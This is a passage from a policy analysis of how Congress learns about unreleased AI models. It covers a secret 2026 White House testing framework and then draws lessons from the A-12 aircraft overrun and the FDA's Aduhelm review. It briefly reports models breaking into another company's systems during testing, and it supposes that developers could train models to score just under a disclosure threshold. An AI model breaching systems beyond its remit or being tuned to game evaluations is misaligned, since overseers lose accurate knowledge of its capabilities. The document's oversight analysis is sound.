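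The administration does not appear to have answered in public. It could have replied privately, but other requests for information continued after the deadline. In early September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. In October, two Democratic senators asked officials about the industry's influence on it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

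### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy had already filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies on August 7, asking for the text of the framework, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. It requested the same for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office, addressed the substance of the requests before the nonprofit sued on September 1. It said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

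The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, ONCD withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the letter:

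| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and privileges for internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | The same privileges |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

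In the index, the earliest messages about trusted partners are dated June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government was therefore approving users of certain models before it had finished the rules for approving them. This supports the senators' complaint that the government was deciding case by case, though the administration could answer that it had to act on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 before the rules were ready.

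The government cited the draft executive order as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so its legal reasoning is still secret. This secrecy matters much more for compulsory measures like the June directive than for the framework, because an agency needs little special authority to test a model that a company hands over willingly. The senators had asked separately for the directive's legal basis.

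### The administration's reasons

The administration's case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmarks and the threshold. A hostile government that knew exactly what the NSA tested for could learn which kinds of attack worry the agency most, and a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But officials may share their assessments with developers, so the risk of developers gaming the tests cannot justify keeping the threshold from Congress alone.

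The administration has given different explanations for not publishing the framework. In August, the White House official treated it as unclassified but chose not to publish it. Semafor reported that administration officials had told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote it. By October, ONCD was arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and relying on the exemption for classified information.

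Both positions could be correct if officials classified the framework after August 3. President Obama's order on classification allows them to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official directs the decision or is personally involved in it. Alternatively, the official may have spoken imprecisely in August, and part of the text was already classified. In that case, everyone who reviewed those parts on August 4 should have had a security clearance, which seems unlikely for staff from so many companies. The index does not show which explanation is correct.

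ONCD maintains that none of the seven pages is safe to release, which is also hard to believe. The framework reportedly includes an assurance that it does not restrict open models after their release. Publishing that sentence would reassure the companies concerned without helping an enemy. Protect Democracy may still lose on this point, because judges usually defer to the executive branch on harm to national security.

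The privilege for internal deliberation looks weaker. It protects advice that officials give each other before a decision, but the White House had described the framework as complete. In 2001, the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* that the exemption did not cover papers exchanged with outside groups pursuing their own interests. That decision would help the nonprofit if the companies received the text itself and not just a description.

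The government has a stronger case for withholding the names of trusted partners. It says it derived them from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted, and hackers might well attack an organization if they knew it had early access to a powerful hacking model. But it could publish the criteria for choosing partners, or say whether foreign governments qualify, without naming anyone. Publishing the criteria would also help address suspicions of favoritism. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues that the administration has already punished AI companies for limiting how it could use their technology. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes that concern plausible, although the company was among those invited to comment on the draft.

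The administration's general reason for the order was to strengthen cybersecurity and protect infrastructure while keeping the country's lead in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). None of these goals requires keeping secrets from Congress, and the exemptions that ONCD relies on do not apply to committees with authority over the subject. The administration could have given the seven pages to the intelligence committees in a secure room without revealing anything to an adversary.

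### The request to hold models back from British testers

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Politico reported this on September 24, citing a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, and Reuters relayed the report in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated reason was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

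The request fits the sequence in the executive order, under which the government gets a covered model first and "other trusted partners" get it afterwards. UK AISI would therefore have to wait even if it counts as a trusted partner. In August, it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The British government did not respond when Axios asked about it.

The security argument has some merit, because Mythos had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours, and every additional group with access to such a model gives spies another target. But Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence allies, and UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview without any reported leak. A short delay would also do little for American security if repairs take months, and the slow progress in fixing the flaws Mythos found suggests that they do.

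The effect on legislators depends on the length of the delay. If the American review takes a week, British testers may still finish their work before release. If it takes the full 30 days and the developer then releases the model quickly, British testers may have to test the model after release. Congress would lose a source of evidence, which would matter more because CAISI had been told to stop publishing its own reviews. British ministers could not tell Parliament about the dangers of a model that their institute had not yet received.

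### How developers came to know more than legislators

Developers always know more than Congress about their own models, but in 2026 some also came to know more than Congress about the government's policy.

| Subject | What developers learned | What Congress learned |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for covered models | Officials may share assessments with them | The order provides no way to find out |
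| Text of the framework | Three commented on a draft, and more reviewed it on August 4 | No public sign that members have received it |
| Trusted partners | Government messages named those approved | No public sign that members have received the names |
| Grounds for the June directive | Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department for 18 days | Five senators knew of a "narrow jailbreak finding" and were still asking about the standards in August |

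Protect Democracy, a party to a lawsuit, asserts that Congress has not seen the rules at all, but officials may have shown them to a few members in private. If they did, those members have not said so, and their colleagues are no better informed.

The gap affected at least one decision Congress had to make. GOLD EAGLE depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives legal protections to companies that share information about security flaws. Those protections were due to expire on September 30, and in August the Senate voted to extend them to December 11. A senior official had said that without them the program would be "fundamentally challenged". When the administration announced GOLD EAGLE in July, it did not name the participating companies, give their terms or identify the program's legal basis. Senators who relied on public information therefore could not check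 how the companies were using the protections, even if the companies told them why they needed them.

State legislators had the same problem. Protect Democracy told the court that California's legislature faced votes on its own AI standards without having seen the federal framework. Of those involved in the debate, only federal officials and the companies that had attended the briefings would know whether a state law duplicated or conflicted with the federal rules. In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026), a California state senator whose district includes parts of Silicon Valley supported the lawsuit.

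A developer in this position can gain influence without misleading anyone. If a senator proposes a new testing requirement, the company's lobbyist can reply that the federal process already covers it. The senator cannot check this without seeing the framework, and a nondisclosure agreement may prevent the lobbyist from sharing it. The company's competitors may not have seen it either, so they may be unable to correct the claim.

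Congress could close much of this gap without a new law, since a committee chair can request the framework and subpoena it if the administration refuses. But the senators who wrote in August and October were all Democrats in a Republican Senate, so none of them could issue a subpoena.

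## Secret weapons programmes and the briefing of Congress

Congress has been judging secret defense technology for much longer than secret AI. Federal law requires the Secretary of Defense to tell certain committees about special access programmes, the most tightly restricted classified programmes. No comparable law covers unreleased AI models. Despite the defense requirement, Secretary Dick Cheney gave Congress a badly mistaken account of the A-12 Avenger II, a Navy stealth bomber, in April 1990. The Navy cancelled the A-12 less than nine months later, after the government had spent nearly $3 billion without receiving an aircraft.

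### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Section 119 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in December 1987, governs the Pentagon's special access programmes. The reports go to the "defense committees", meaning the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of each chamber and the appropriations subcommittees on defense. As printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the section has four main requirements:

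- By March 1 each year, the Secretary of Defense describes every special access programme in the budget, with its milestones, its cost so far, its estimated total cost, and estimates for the current year and the next five.
- By February 1, the Secretary reports each new programme, explains why it needs special access status, and identifies existing programmes with similar technology or a similar mission.
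- No programme may start until 30 days after the committees receive notice of it.
- The Secretary normally gives 14 days' notice before changing a programme's classification or making secrets about it public.

The first two duties appear to have lapsed. According to an editorial note in the U.S. Code, the requirement for annual reports ended on December 31, 2021. An online copy of the Code's *Special access programs*, checked in August 2026, still contains the old wording, so a reader could easily mistake it for a current duty. The 30-day notice still applies because it is not an annual report. The committees can also ask for the same figures whenever they consider the defense budget.

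The Secretary may leave particular information out of a report if including it would harm national security, but must then give that information, and the reason for withholding it, jointly to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. This is at most twelve people in Congress, counting the two subcommittees. Officials call programmes handled this way "waived" programmes. The waiver does not extend to the 30-day notice, though the statute does not specify how much information a notice must contain.

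The requirement to brief leaders "jointly" protects the minority party, because the Pentagon cannot tell only the chair. An AI developer can brief one party, or hold a demonstration that the committee's top Democrat cannot attend, as Anthropic did in May 2026. But even the Pentagon's joint briefings reach only a handful of leaders, who are not allowed to discuss the programme with their colleagues and have few cleared aides, so they are poorly placed to notice a wrong cost estimate.

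Congress has also tried to stop officials from narrowing access further. *Title 10, §119a* of the U.S. Code bars the heads of the Pentagon and the intelligence community from taking away the defense committees' access to any classified programme the committees could already see when the defense authorization act for 2022 became law. Legislators have no such protection with an AI developer, which can stop inviting them to briefings.

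### What a contractor may tell a legislator

Section 119 requires the Secretary to report and gives the contractor no role. An engineer who knows that a secret aircraft is too heavy generally needs permission from the agency running the programme to tell a legislator, because the government controls the information. The legislator must also have access to the programme, which is largely up to the Pentagon for members outside the defense committees.

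A 1996 provision, printed next to the U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs*, requires the secrecy agreements it covers to forbid unauthorized disclosure of classified information, but also to make clear that they do not bar disclosures to Congress. An agency therefore cannot use such an agreement to silence someone who has gone to a committee. But the provision does not give anyone an unlimited right to brief members of Congress, and an employee whose company depends on the programme has strong reasons not to test the limits.

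Officials decide what Congress hears about a secret weapons programme, so the risk of selective disclosure lies mainly with the government, as the A-12 showed. AI developers are in nearly the opposite position, since they can show a senator their own test results without anyone's permission.

### The A-12 contract

The Navy wanted the A-12 to replace the A-6, an aging carrier-based bomber. In January 1988 it gave the development contract to a team of General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, which agreed to build eight test aircraft and fly the first in June 1990. The Navy planned to buy 858 production aircraft. The programme had special access status from the beginning.

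The contract set a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion. The government would pay 60 percent of any costs between the two, and the companies would pay the other 40 percent and everything above the ceiling.

The ceiling protected taxpayers, but it also gave the companies a reason to make optimistic forecasts. Each month the government paid them 80 percent of the costs they had incurred. Those payments would shrink as soon as the official forecast of the final cost rose above the ceiling, so an honest forecast would have cost them cash immediately.

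The work went badly almost from the start. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), the companies had too little experience with the advanced composite materials the design required, drawings and parts came late, and the aircraft ended up 8,000 pounds overweight. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas were also competing against each other to build a stealth fighter for the Air Force, and a Pentagon analyst told the magazine that they were unwilling to share technology that could have helped.

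### Who knew, and when

The Navy's own inquiry and the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) later established how far each warning had been passed on. John Betti, who appears below, was the Pentagon's head of acquisition.

| Date | Who knew | What they knew | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | Costs could exceed the ceiling by $200 million | The programme manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, reported a lower figure |
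| August 1989 | The contractors | A design review had found serious technical problems | They did not report the effect on cost and schedule |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | $500 million over the ceiling and a year late | The comptroller withdrew the draft after Betti and the Navy Secretary disagreed |
| Late March 1990 | Gary Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst | At least $1 billion over the ceiling | His superior mentioned an overrun to Cheney twice, without emphasis |
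| April 13, 1990 | The chief executive of General Dynamics | Perhaps $100 million to $300 million over | Accounts differ on whether he told Betti |
| May 4, 1990 | Both contractors | Very likely to exceed the ceiling | They told Elberfeld, whose superiors kept it from the Navy's acquisition chief |
| June 1, 1990 | Both contractors | An overrun they could not absorb, a long delay, and specifications they could not meet | They formally told the Navy |

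Christle needed only a day or two to reach his estimate, because the evidence was in the contractors' own monthly reports. By April 1990 the contractors had done 37 percent of the work and overspent by $459 million, yet they forecast a final overrun of only $354 million. They were therefore predicting they would do the rest of the work for $105 million less than planned.

Cost analysts check such forecasts with an index: the planned cost of completed work divided by its actual cost. The Navy told the Inspector General that the A-12's index was 0.71 in December 1990, so each dollar was buying 71 cents' worth of planned work. At that rate, a job planned at $3.98 billion would cost about $5.6 billion (3.98 ÷ 0.71). The Navy expected the remaining work to run even further over its planned cost and forecast $7.5 billion.

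### What Cheney told Congress

On April 26, 1990, Cheney reported to the House Armed Services Committee on a review of four major aircraft. He said the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that the contractors would complete development within the ceiling. He also cut the planned purchase to 620 aircraft.

Betti's staff mentioned a possible overrun at briefings he attended on March 28 and April 5, and at the second they put it at $1 billion. But Betti thought Christle's figure was out of line with the other evidence and did not treat it as urgent. Instead, he asked the contractors for their views. In his April 17 memo to Cheney, he passed on those views but left out his own staff's conclusion. When Betti resigned in December, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that he had given Cheney "general assurances" from the contractors.

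The Department of Defense Inspector General found no evidence that anyone in Cheney's office had deliberately suppressed Christle's estimate, but faulted Betti for a lack of skepticism. The case shows that a speaker at a private briefing can mislead legislators in good faith. Cheney gave the committee the version he believed, and its members had no way of knowing that a Pentagon analyst disagreed.

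The Pentagon's written reports were no more useful. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traced their timing in *Navy A-12* (1990). The report sent on April 25 still showed 858 aircraft and a first flight in June 1990. Cheney contradicted the aircraft figure the next day. The Pentagon did not send the next report, dated June, until October 29, after both chambers had passed the defense spending bill and adjourned.

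On May 31, the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion, one day before the contractors formally disclosed the overrun.

### The Beach inquiry

In July 1990, the Secretary of the Navy ordered an inquiry into why the official account had been so wrong. Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led it, and his team questioned people under oath at every level, from the contractors' plants to the top of the Pentagon. He reported on November 28.

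Beach concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problem if people had used them properly. The contractors should have reported the likely overrun during Cheney's review, and Elberfeld had misjudged the evidence. His superiors had failed too. In May, Rear Admiral John Calvert had told Elberfeld not to bring his written summary of the problems to a meeting with the Navy's acquisition chief, and Elberfeld had kept quiet there. The Navy censured and reassigned two officers and made a third retire early.

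Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, asked the Inspector General in October for an audit in addition to the Navy's inquiry, partly because the two companies' public accounts did not match. General Dynamics had reported a $450 million loss on the A-12 and McDonnell Douglas had reported none, although they had agreed to share profits and losses equally. Congress had received a better clue about a secret aircraft from a quarterly report to investors than from the Secretary of Defense's testimony.

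### How secrecy narrowed the circle of critics

Wayne Abba, a Pentagon analyst who worked for Christle, explains in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that his office routinely checked the costs of large defense contracts and often found problems before the armed services reported them. It could not check the A-12 because the programme was secret. Christle got access in March 1990 only because Betti's deputy arranged it for the review. Abba is not a neutral witness, since he admired Christle and later testified as an expert for the government against the contractors, but the official reports support him on this point.

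Secrecy had kept Christle out of the A-12 programme until late, and his unfamiliarity with it then became a reason to discount him. Betti called him "very knowledgeable" but also "a new kid on the block", and preferred the assurances of people who had worked on the aircraft for years. An independent expert whom senators brought to a single AI demonstration would be open to the same objection.

Secrecy also gave the contractors some control over the people checking them. In January 1990, members of the Pentagon's independent cost group visited General Dynamics in Fort Worth. Under security rules, they had to hand over their notes to the company, which was supposed to review and forward them. The company lost one set, then concluded that the missing notes had contained nothing classified. The loss may have been an accident, but the Department of Defense Inspector General objected to any procedure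 that gave a contractor control over its overseers' work.

Other habits made the programme harder to follow. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, investigators found that people had dropped standard reporting procedures and passed on information by word of mouth. Aides to Cheney and the Navy Secretary could not get access to the programme. Relying on conversation also left it unclear what the head of General Dynamics told Betti on April 13. By one account he said the overrun might reach $300 million, and by another he said only that he still expected to stay within the ceiling.

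Secrecy explains only part of the failure. The Navy's analyst and the comptroller's staff had enough access to raise the alarm in 1989, but other people with access stopped their warnings from going further. GAO also had access. Its staff examined the A-12's costs from August 1989 to July 1990 and visited both contractors, but GAO did not publish its report until December 31. The most damaging month for Congress was April 1990, when Christle already had the data and his superiors had his estimate.

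### The cancellation and the sums

By December 1990, the contractors had conceded that they could not meet the schedule or some of the specifications. In one meeting, they told officials that "Mother [N]ature won't allow correction of all defects", according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. United States* (2009). They asked the government to rewrite the contract to cover their costs, and offered to absorb a loss of $1.5 billion.

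Cheney met senior officials on January 5, 1991, and asked how much more the aircraft would cost, but nobody could tell him. He decided not to ask Congress for the money, and two days later the Navy terminated the contract for default, meaning it held the contractors at fault.

GAO officials testified in April 1991 that Congress had appropriated $6.74 billion for the A-12 and that the Navy had spent $2.97 billion of it (Math and Hathaway, *Information on the A-12 Default Termination*, 1991). About $2.7 billion went to the two contractors. Half of that paid for six design and management reviews. The documents from these reviews and other tests filled about 125 file-cabinet drawers, according to GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991). The other $1.35 billion paid for unfinished work that the Navy had not accepted, and the Navy demanded this money back. The contractors had spent $3.88 billion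 altogether, so they had also lost heavily.

Estimates of the final development cost were still far apart. The contractors' figure was $5.4 billion and the Navy's was $7.5 billion, while the Pentagon's independent cost group had put it at $10.6 billion, including the government's own costs. The cost group had little technical insight into the problems that flight tests might reveal, so its figure was uncertain too. But a legislator who had heard only from the contractors would not have known how wide the range was.

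### Why the F-117 succeeded

Some secret programmes succeed. Lockheed developed the F-117, a stealth attack aircraft for the Air Force, under restrictions similar to the A-12's in the late 1970s. It first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not publicly acknowledge it until 1988. F-117s attacked Baghdad on the first night of the Gulf War, ten days after the Navy cancelled the A-12.

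The most important difference between the F-117 and A-12 programmes was probably early testing. Lockheed flew two small demonstrators before the Air Force committed to full development of the F-117. GAO noted that the A-12 contract did not require prototypes before full-scale development. People inside the F-117 programme could therefore judge the central idea from test flights, while those inside the A-12 programme were still relying on forecasts when the money ran short.

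The F-117 was also easier to develop than the A-12. It operated from runways rather than aircraft carriers, and Lockheed, which led the work alone, borrowed major components, including the engine design, from existing aircraft. The Air Force bought 59 production aircraft, a small fraction of the number the Navy planned for the A-12.

Comparing two aircraft cannot show how often secrecy causes failure. The F-117 entered service four years before Congress passed section 119, so its success is not evidence that the reporting rules work. F-117 managers may also have ignored warnings. The A-12's internal disputes are public because the programme collapsed and investigators questioned everyone involved. Nobody had the same reason to question those who worked on the F-117, because it succeeded.

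The F-117 may even have contributed to the A-12's failure. The contractors sued in June 1991, arguing among other things that the government had learned how to build stealth aircraft from the F-117 and the B-2 bomber but had not shared this "superior knowledge" with them. Ten members of their legal team got access to secrets of both programmes. After witnesses twice revealed military secrets that neither side's lawyers were cleared to know, the Air Force warned that further questions were too dangerous, and the trial court ended that line of inquiry.

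The lower courts spent years considering whether the Navy was right to blame the contractors. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that if secrecy prevented a court from hearing a plausible defense, the government could not win on its own claim either. The Court left each side with the money it already had and sent the case back to a lower court. Abba writes that the parties settled in 2014. More than two decades of litigation did not establish whether the government withheld knowledge that could have saved the aircraft.

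### Checks that AI briefings lack

The government was the A-12's customer, so it could specify in advance what the contractors had to deliver. When no aircraft flew in June 1990, everyone could see that the contractors had missed their date, regardless of the briefings. An AI developer sets its own goals for an unreleased model and can change them without telling anyone. A senator who hears that a model is "on track" or "safe enough" usually has no agreed standard to hold the developer to.

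The contract also gave officials a right to the contractors' records. When government auditors began to use this right seriously, in the summer of 1990, they found that the contractors' low forecasts had led to $227 million in overpayments, which the Navy recovered by reducing later payments. CAISI and the British AI Security Institute, by contrast, have to negotiate access with each developer. Agencies often buy access to a finished model, but this does not ordinarily entitle them to inspect its training or its failed tests.

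Audit rights help only if auditors use them, and Beach found that government auditors at both A-12 plants had not carried out essential checks. The problem extended beyond the A-12. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (1992) reports that officials managing the contracts it reviewed did not routinely use the most timely signs of cost overruns. Congress's own auditors also had trouble getting access. In April 1991, Math and Hathaway told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon had not given GAO enough access to judge why the department had let the contractors delay repaying the $1.35 billion.

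Congress's strongest check on defense programmes is its control of the budget. Cheney could not rescue the A-12 without asking Congress for more money, and that forced him to ask what it would cost. After the cancellation, about $3.7 billion remained unspent, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991). GAO's *1992 Navy Budget* (1991) identified $893.5 million that Congress could take back. Developers of advanced AI get most of their money from private investment and sales, so Congress cannot stop an unreleased model by withholding funds. It can cut the budgets of the agencies that test models, but it would then know less about them.

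These checks let the Pentagon discover its mistake and stop paying for it, but they did not give Congress an accurate account at the time. Christle's analysis came closest to doing that, and it required an expert with no stake in the programme, the contractors' detailed records, and a few days. Congress could ask for the same conditions in AI by having a government tester examine a developer's complete test logs before a briefing and tell members where the briefing differs from the logs. The tester would have to report directly to members rather than through officials who favoured the developer, because Christle's estimate got lost at that stage.

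### Where the comparison fails

The A-12's advocates hid the aircraft's weaknesses because they wanted Congress to believe it would work, so a skeptical legislator knew to discount their claims. It is less obvious which way to adjust an AI developer's claims. A developer may exaggerate a model's abilities to impress customers and policymakers, or play them down to avoid restrictions, and it may do both in different meetings.

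The truth about the A-12 was also likely to come out over time, because a cost overrun grows until someone has to pay for it. When an AI developer fails to mention a model's dangerous ability, no similar pressure forces disclosure, and legislators may learn of it only when somebody misuses the model, or never.

The A-12 mainly harmed taxpayers, the Navy and the two companies, all of them connected to the contract. An unfinished aircraft also stays in the factory, whereas OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was still testing them. The government therefore has an interest in unreleased models that it isn't buying, and procurement rules offer little guidance on how to protect that interest. Drug regulation may be a closer analogy, since the Food and Drug Administration can demand evidence about a product that a private company has developed with its own money.

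## Confidential meetings between drug companies and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs, and it usually gives them confidential advice for years beforehand. Some of this advice comes in pre-submission meetings, which a company holds with agency scientists before it applies for approval. Like an AI developer briefing a senator, the company describes an unfinished product that it knows far better than its listeners do. But the FDA asks for written questions and evidence in advance, keeps official minutes, and publishes much of the record if it approves the drug. Officials did much of their review of Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, outside this procedure, and Congress spent 18 months investigating the review.

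### How a meeting works

*Formal Meetings Between the FDA and Sponsors or Applicants of PDUFA Products* (FDA, 2026), issued in August, sets out the current procedure. Companies normally study a drug in three phases, from small safety trials (phase 1) to large trials that test whether it works (phase 3). They can request six types of meeting with the FDA during this process.

| Type | Purpose | Meeting held within | Evidence due | FDA's preliminary answers |
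|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Restart stalled development or address an important safety issue | 30 days of request | With the request | 2 days before |
| B | Milestones, such as the last check before an application | 60 days | 30 days before | 2 days before |
| B (end of phase) | Plan the next trials, usually after phase 2 | 70 days | 50 days before | 5 days before |
| C | Other questions about development or review | 75 days | 47 days before (with the request for some) | 5 days before |
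| D | One or two narrow issues | 50 days | With the request | 5 days before |
| INTERACT | Unusual problems with a novel product, before human testing | 75 days | With the request | 5 days before |

The FDA negotiates these deadlines with the drug industry under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which Congress passed in 1992 and renews every five years. Companies pay fees that help fund the agency's reviews, and the FDA commits to a timetable. The current commitments run through fiscal year 2027.

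A typical meeting goes through six steps:

1. The company sends a written request with an agenda, the names of everyone it plans to bring, and no more than ten questions.
2. The FDA replies within 14 or 21 days. It can refuse a meeting that comes too early in a drug's development, and for some types it can answer in writing instead.
3. The company sends a package summarizing its evidence. It should give figures instead of merely calling a result significant, and state whether it changed its analyses or measures of success during a trial.
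4. FDA staff agree among themselves on preliminary answers and send them to the company. If these settle everything, the two sides can cancel the meeting, and the answers become the official record.
5. An FDA official chairs the meeting. The company rarely needs to give a presentation because the staff already have the evidence. Nobody may record the discussion, but someone, usually from the company, sums up what the two sides agreed.
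6. The FDA issues minutes within 30 days, listing agreements, disagreements and next steps. A company that thinks they are wrong can object in writing, and the agency can attach the objection to the record.

The third step makes selective disclosure harder. A company that switched to a more flattering measure halfway through a trial must either admit it or leave out something the FDA specifically asks for. The summary in the fifth step is an easy way to catch misunderstandings. A similar summary might have immediately clarified what the head of the NSA meant when he told Senator Warner about Mythos.

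### Which advice binds the FDA

Most FDA advice to drug companies does not bind the agency. Under FDA regulations, an official's spoken advice to a company is that official's best judgment at the time, and the agency may later take a different view. The FDA's guidance on meetings also consists of recommendations, except where it cites a law or regulation.

Agreements about how to run a trial carry more weight. If a company and the FDA agree on the design of phase 3 trials at an end-of-phase 2 meeting, the regulations presume that trials following it are adequately designed, unless there is a significant scientific development. A company can get a firmer commitment by asking for a special protocol assessment, a written agreement on the plan for a particular trial. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can change that agreement only if the company consents or the responsible director finds a substantial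 new scientific issue essential to judging safety or effectiveness.

Neither agreement guarantees approval, since the drug may still fail the trial. The agreements commit the company and the FDA to a test before anyone knows the result, which makes it harder for the company to pick a favorable measure afterwards and for the FDA to demand a tougher one.

### What stays secret and what comes out

Before it approves a drug, the FDA will not normally even confirm that a company has asked to test it in people unless the company has already made the request public. The company, however, is free to tell investors that a meeting with the FDA went well, and the agency generally cannot publish the minutes to correct a misleading account.

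When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must by law publish the "action package" within 30 days. This contains the scientific reviews, the reasons for the decision and an account of disagreements among the reviewers, with trade secrets removed. The FDA often publishes meeting minutes with it, and since 2025 has also published some rejection letters. If a company abandons a drug before applying for approval, though, the public may never see what the company told the agency.

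Congressional committees with authority over the subject do not have to wait for approval, because the secrecy rule in federal drug law, like the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, does not apply to them.

### Whether early meetings help

The FDA hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to find out why the agency approved some applications at the first attempt and not others. The firm's *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2006) covered 77 applications from fiscal years 2002 to 2004. Of the 46 products with an end-of-phase 2 meeting, 52 percent were approved in the first round of review, compared with 29 percent of products without one. The gap was smaller for meetings held shortly before the application, at 47 percent against 33 percent, perhaps because those meetings mostly dealt with formatting.

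The percentages correspond to 24 of 46 products with the meeting and 6 of 21 without. The consultants considered these numbers too small for statistical analysis. On a simple chi-squared test, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time if the meetings made no difference.

Booz Allen Hamilton's *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2008) added applications from 2005 to 2007, and the result reversed in this newer group. Of the 66 products with an end-of-phase 2 meeting, 44 percent won approval the first time, compared with 79 percent of those without. The 66 products made up 78 percent of the group, so about 19 had no meeting. Combining the two periods gives first-time approval rates of about 47 percent with the meeting and 53 percent without, so citing only the 2006 figure is misleading.

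Differences between companies could explain part of the 2006 result. In that study, companies that had already won an FDA approval succeeded at the first attempt 51 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for newcomers. Booz Allen Hamilton found in 2008 that larger, more experienced companies made more use of early meetings. An experienced company knows how to design a trial and assemble an application, so it might have done just as well without the meeting. A fair comparison would compare companies with similar experience and similar drugs.

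The bias can also make the meetings look less useful than they are. Companies with straightforward drugs may skip the meeting because they have nothing to ask, which leaves more of the difficult drugs among the companies that attend. By 2005 most companies were holding these meetings, so the few that did not may have had unusually easy cases. Neither study can separate this effect from the effect of the advice.

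There is better evidence that finding problems early helps. In the 2008 study, the FDA approved 40 percent of applications at the first attempt when it had identified a major deficiency before the company applied, but only 19 percent when it found one during the review. But problems that show up early may simply be easier to fix. Companies also ignored many warnings. In the 2006 study, 71 percent of applications with important problems identified beforehand still had them when the FDA made its first decision.

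Approval rates are a poor measure of whether meetings serve the public. Approvals will rise if meetings lead companies to run better trials, but also if months of friendly contact make officials less critical. To tell which happened, researchers would have to check whether the approved drugs turned out to work, which Booz Allen did not attempt.

### Biogen's year of joint work with the FDA

Aduhelm (aducanumab) removes amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large, identically designed trials of the drug in March 2019 after an interim analysis suggested they would fail. After more data came in, one trial appeared to show that the drug slowed patients' decline, but the other did not.

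*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) is the main account of what followed. Staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees wrote the report after reviewing more than 500,000 pages from the FDA and Biogen. In May 2019, Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the results with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. The FDA told the committees that such conversations at conferences were common.

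At the formal meeting on June 14, the two sides agreed to analyze the data together in a "working group". Over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The report lists at least 45 working-group meetings that included Dunn and a Biogen vice president, seven without them, and 66 other calls and email exchanges. These add up to 118, which is consistent with "at least 115", but the report does not explain the difference.

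The true total is unknown because the FDA did not keep a complete record. The 66 calls and exchanges had no official record beyond scheduling emails. Staff also identified at least four working-group meetings for which the agency could not produce a summary. An FDA reviewer said that Biogen had kept the records of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the agency, although the FDA normally writes the official minutes.

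The FDA's own statisticians were skeptical of the evidence, and in September 2019 one of them concluded in an internal presentation that it did not meet the legal standard for effectiveness. Officials stopped inviting the statisticians to the working group around October, after they had raised concerns about the analyses, but Biogen remained in the discussions.

### The joint briefing document

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts for advice on difficult drugs, and a committee met to discuss Aduhelm on November 6, 2020. Normally the company and the FDA each write a briefing document, so the experts can compare the company's case with the FDA's assessment. For Aduhelm, the company and the FDA wrote one document together.

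The FDA had written a joint document with a drug company only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Its cancer office told internal reviewers that it would have hesitated to write one if FDA staff disagreed about the evidence, as they did about Aduhelm. The statisticians received a draft only two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after others had begun writing. Biogen could read drafts of the FDA's replies to its arguments. On October 9, the agency asked Biogen to move a paragraph by FDA staff to the company's own section, where it appeared in the final version.

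A reader who thought two independent parties had reached similar conclusions would therefore have been partly mistaken. A senator could make the same mistake about an agency's assessment of a model if the developer helped write it. In judging a document's independence, who drafted each part and who had a chance to object matter more than whose names are on it.

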